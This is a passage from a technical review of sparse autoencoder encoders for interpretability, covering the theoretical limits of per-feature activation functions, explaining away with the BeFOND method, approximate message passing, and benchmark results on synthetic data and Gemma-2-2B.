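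*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical study, compares recovered feature values with true ones. It argues that SAEs generally shrink features that share dimensions with others, more so when more features interfere, and that some features vanish altogether. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and have values 5 and 2, the activation is 5 − 2 = 3, and an SAE returns 3 and 0. This shrinkage does not come from an L1 penalty, so replacing the penalty with a gate would not remove it.

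A direct test would group a feature's pre-activations into narrow bins, average the feature's true values in each bin, and compare the resulting curve with the SAE's activation function. Each average is the posterior mean given the trained encoder's pre-activations, including any interference in them. Data like those of SynthSAEBench are sufficient for this test, and running it on L1-trained and gated SAEs at the same L0 would measure how far each is from the optimum.

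## What a separate rule for each feature cannot do when features overlap

Soft thresholding, gates and the scalar posterior mean all estimate a feature from that feature's reading alone. When feature directions overlap, the rest of the activation vector also contains evidence about the feature. A better activation function cannot use that evidence because it still receives only the one reading.

### A limit on every activation function

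Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a model in which independent features are each either off or on at a fixed strength, and the activation vector is a = Dx plus standard Gaussian noise. A feature's posterior mean is then its activity probability. If direction d₁ is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other direction d₂, no weights w, offset b and scalar function f make f(w·a + b) equal feature 1's activity probability for every a.

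The proof is short for two features. Moving a changes the log-odds of feature 1 fastest in the direction

d₁ − B·d₂,

where B is the amount by which the probability of feature 2 drops if feature 1 is assumed to be on. B is near zero when the input shows clearly that feature 2 is on or off, and larger when there is doubt, so the direction turns as the input changes. A function of w·a + b can only change along w, which is fixed.

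The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs that share weights between gate and magnitude, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. For almost every dictionary, it applies to every feature. It does not cover TopK, because whether TopK keeps a feature depends on the other readings. But TopK compares only the sizes of readings, so a feature with a large reading can displace another just as easily whether or not the two overlap.

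O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a noise-free version of this limitation. They consider N features, of which at most K are active (K ≥ 2), compressed into M < N dimensions by a matrix with the restricted isometry property. Searching for the sparsest explanation of each input can recover the features exactly, but an encoder with one linear layer and one activation function cannot do so for all inputs. The encoder's N linear readings depend on only M numbers, and applying a function to each reading separately does not undo the compression. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the trained encoder replaces a separate search for each input.

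### Explaining away

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1, and both measurements have noise with standard deviation 1.05. Suppose the lawn measures 2. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities of rain and the sprinkler when the roof measures 1.5, halfway between dry and wet, and when it measures 3, the value for a wet roof.

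| Explanation | Roof at 1.5 | Roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.421 | 0.023 |
| Rain only | 0.287 | 0.944 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.287 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The sprinkler's total probability falls from 0.29 to 0.03, although the sprinkler does not affect the roof and the lawn is equally wet in both cases. Statisticians call this explaining away, because the wet roof is evidence for rain, and rain accounts for the wet lawn.

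An encoder whose weights point along the sprinkler's direction uses only the lawn's wetness, so it returns the same estimate both times. A trained encoder can do better by subtracting some of the roof's wetness. Vafaii and colleagues numerically fitted the best encoder of this kind, allowing any weights and any activation function, and compared it with their iterative method, BeFOND.

| Sprinkler's estimated probability | Roof at 1.5 | Roof at 3 |
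|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Best single-projection encoder | 0.139 | 0.064 |
| BeFOND | 0.229 | 0.020 |

The encoder's direction tilts 20 degrees away from the lawn axis, which is a compromise because the ideal tilt depends on the readings. When the lawn reading is 2, the ideal tilt is almost zero if the roof reading is −1 or 5, since rain is then clearly absent or clearly present. The ideal tilt is 44 degrees at a roof reading of 1.5 and reaches 75 degrees near 2.3.

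BeFOND has no encoder. It starts from the prior and repeatedly updates each feature's log-odds, adding the evidence along the feature's own direction and subtracting, for every other feature, the overlap times that feature's current probability. Raising the probability of rain therefore lowers the sprinkler's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior, which measures how wrong a set of probabilities is, averaged 0.0085 over inputs for BeFOND and 0.0216 for the encoder. BeFOND's estimate is still too low at a roof reading of 1.5, because it treats the features as independent given the input and so cannot represent "one or the other, but probably not both".

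The iteration provably beats every single-projection encoder on this measure when features are weak enough relative to the noise. If all directions have the same length, it is enough for that length to be below two noise standard deviations. With stronger features, the iteration can converge to one of several competing explanations, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### When the scalar problem is exact

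The scalar problem is exact when the directions are orthogonal. It is also exact for a large random matrix D with more columns than rows, provided that an algorithm refines the estimates over many rounds, as in approximate message passing, which Bayati and Montanari analysed.

Schniter (2019), in *A Simple Derivation of AMP and its State Evolution via First-Order Cancellation*, explains how it works. The data a = Dx + noise have m entries, x has n, and the entries of D are random with variance 1/m. Starting from f = 0, each round has three steps:

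- Compute the residual v = a − Df + correction, the part of the data that the current estimate f leaves unexplained.
- Compute the readings y = f + Dᵀv.
- Apply the denoiser to each reading to get the new f.

The correction is the previous round's residual multiplied by the sum of the denoiser's slopes at the previous readings, divided by m. For soft thresholding, the slope is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the multiplier is the number of non-zero estimates divided by m.

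The first round has no correction, and each reading is the true value plus many small, independent terms whose sum is close to Gaussian. From the second round on, f depends on D, so the terms are no longer independent. Schniter works out how a single entry of D affects the estimate and finds that the correction cancels the leading dependent term. What remains behaves like fresh Gaussian noise. Schniter's argument is heuristic, but other researchers have proved the result.

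Because the noise stays Gaussian, its variance T is enough to predict the whole algorithm:

next T = measurement noise variance + (n/m) × (average error of the denoiser at noise variance T).

In every round, then, the denoiser faces the scalar problem, and its error determines how noisy the next round's readings will be.

### Schniter's simulation

Schniter compared the posterior mean with soft thresholding on Bernoulli–Gaussian signals with ε = 0.1 and a slab standard deviation of 1. The soft threshold was τ = 1.14, the minimax value for that ε. There were half as many measurements as unknowns, and the measurement noise had variance 0.001. Soft thresholding had the larger error, as expected. With 300 unknowns, the recursion predicted the average error fairly well, but individual runs varied considerably. With 30,000 unknowns, the runs nearly matched each other and the prediction. With 3,000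 unknowns, the errors in the fifth round's readings were very close to Gaussian for both denoisers.

Running the recursion with these settings shows how large the difference is. Always estimating zero would give an average error of 0.1.

| Average error | After one round | After convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.038 | 0.00019 |
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.14 | 0.045 | 0.00085 |

Soft thresholding's error is only 18% higher after one round but about 4.5 times as high after convergence. The gap compounds because each round's leftover error becomes noise in the next.

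An SAE encoder performs only the first round, so the interference from other features stays at its initial level, which in this example is 200 times the measurement noise. Repeating the weaker denoiser gives an error about 45 times lower than a single pass of the best denoiser.

An SAE may benefit less than this. The simulation assumes that D is known and random, and Schniter notes that the algorithm often diverges on structured matrices such as those of the Fourier transform. A learned dictionary is not random and may not be correct. A trained encoder can also reduce interference in its single pass.

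### How much a better activation function can gain

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, calculated how far trained weights can go. They studied the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which one linear layer compresses sparse features and a second linear layer followed by a ReLU decodes them. The features are independent and equally frequent, and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In large trained models the interference in each reading was close to Gaussian, and its variance cannot be lower than

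(variance of one feature) × (number of features / number of dimensions − 1).

In Schniter's example, this bound is about half the interference in the first round. With interference at that level, a single pass with the posterior mean would still have an error of about 0.02, roughly 100 times the error after convergence.

Cowsik and colleagues prove that, at high sparsity, no elementwise function or filtering step (such as TopK) can improve on ReLU by more than a factor of order log(1/ε), though they summarise the limit as a constant factor. Let r be the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, and let ε be much smaller than r. The loss per feature is at most of order (ε²/r)·log(1/ε) with ReLU, and at least of order ε²/r with any elementwise or filtering rule. At ε = 0.001, log(1/ε) is 6.9.

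Judging by the scalar model, a gate would gain this factor. For strong signals, a gate's error approaches ε times the noise variance, while soft thresholding has additional error from its offset, whose square grows like 2 log(1/ε). Raising the decoder's gain can correct only part of that offset. The advantage of gates over ReLU should therefore keep growing slowly as features get rarer.

Neither kind of rule can go below the lower bound. The bound's proof assumes the decoder knows exactly which features are active, and even then the noise in their readings limits how well it can estimate their strengths. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that gating and TopK do not address this noise, and that accurate feature values require an encoder richer than one linear layer and one activation.

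Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, show that the activation function matters much more when the starting point is a linear decoder. They use a similar model with symmetric features, no offset, and the activation function tᵐ for odd m. A cubic has no threshold, but it shrinks small readings far more than large ones, reducing 0.1 to 0.001 and leaving 1 unchanged. They measure how much the autoencoder reduces the error compared with always estimating zero.

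With d dimensions, a linear decoder achieves a reduction of at most order εd, about the same as storing d features and ignoring the rest. With the power function and more than dᵐ features, the best reduction is of order εdᵐ if ε is at most d⁻ᵐ. For d = 10 and m = 3, the model can store on the order of 1,000 features instead of 10 if each is active on no more than one input in 1,000.

For denser features the bounds no longer match, so the best reduction is known only to lie between order dε^(1/m) and the smaller of εdᵐ and d. Simulations with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions agreed with the theory at low activity rates and were ambiguous at higher ones. If the active values have a well-behaved distribution, the upper limit of order d holds for any decoder, even an iterative one or one that knows which features are active. Iteration can remove interference, but it cannot recover many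 more active values than there are dimensions.

### Better inference or better directions

The calculations above suggest replacing the encoder of a trained SAE with an iterative search. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried this on artificial data with known features. They kept an SAE's learned directions and computed the feature values for each input with FISTA, a fast form of repeated soft thresholding. They tested on feature combinations that did not occur in training because a trained encoder, unlike a fresh search, can rely on familiar combinations.

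With the learned directions, the FISTA search did not close the gap in recovering the true features, but with the true directions it recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned directions are the bottleneck, since many of them are substantially wrong. Learning the dictionary with FISTA from the start gave better directions at small scale but also failed when the number of features was large.

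BeFOND's results appear to support the opposite conclusion, since it uses iterative inference and recovers features much better than SAEs do. Vafaii and colleagues tested it on SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, using a dictionary with as many entries as there were true features. The table gives the average match between learned and true directions (1 is perfect) and the F1 score for detecting when features are active, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of activations found.

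| Model | Match of directions | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| BatchTopK, revised training | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 |
| JumpReLU, revised training | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

With ordinary training, the gated SAEs did worse than the L1-trained one, and about half of JumpReLU's features never activated. The revised training, which Vafaii and colleagues ran once per model, revives inactive features or keeps features from becoming inactive. It closed about 91% of JumpReLU's gap to BeFOND in directions and 81% in F1, so most of the original gap came from how the SAE learned its dictionary rather than from its single projection. The L1-trained SAE did not get revised training, so these results do not show how it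 would compare with the improved gates.

BeFOND also changes the learning rule. Under ordinary gradient descent, a direction's average update is proportional to how often its feature is active, so a feature active on 0.1% of inputs is learned 100 times more slowly than one active on 10%. BeFOND's rule divides out this frequency. In a separate comparison, the full method reached a direction match of 0.500 after 1,000 updates, while a version with the same kind of inference but an ordinary learning rule was still below 0.500 after 100,000. This supports Barin-Pacela and colleagues' emphasis on dictionary learning.

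Inference also affects the learned directions, because the dictionary learns from the inferred values. With 4,096 learned features in 256 dimensions, where overlap is heavy, BeFOND without interaction between features matched the true directions at only 0.281. Letting features suppress overlapping ones raised this to 0.686. The two findings are compatible because explaining away improves the directions only when it is used during training.

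### Results on language models

The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so Vafaii and colleagues measured usefulness instead. They trained BeFOND and several SAEs on 50 million tokens from layer 12. One test measures how well a single feature classifies texts, averaged over 113 tasks. Another, RAVEL, measures whether one attribute of an entity can be changed inside the model without changing the others. With 524,288 features, BeFOND scored 0.789 on classification and 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.774 and 0.748 for the best SAE trained on the same data. With 16,384 features, BatchTopK ranked texts slightly better than BeFOND, and differences between methods were smaller when the classifier could use five features.

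Iterative inference alone did not produce these gains. A baseline that also refines its estimates for each input, but learns its dictionary with the standard optimiser Adam, scored 0.751 on classification and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the SAEs. BeFOND's classification accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, while its RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps.

Other evidence is mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that per-input search with a dictionary learned for that purpose beat TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets they tested. On Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to outperform a classifier trained on the raw activations. Vafaii and colleagues cite a result in which matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time to explain what remains of the input, improved reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B but did worse than ordinary SAEs at classification.

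None of these tests measures the error in feature values, which is the subject of the scalar comparison. BeFOND's features are either on or off, so it outputs the probability that a feature is active, not an estimate of its strength. Training it also took 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE.
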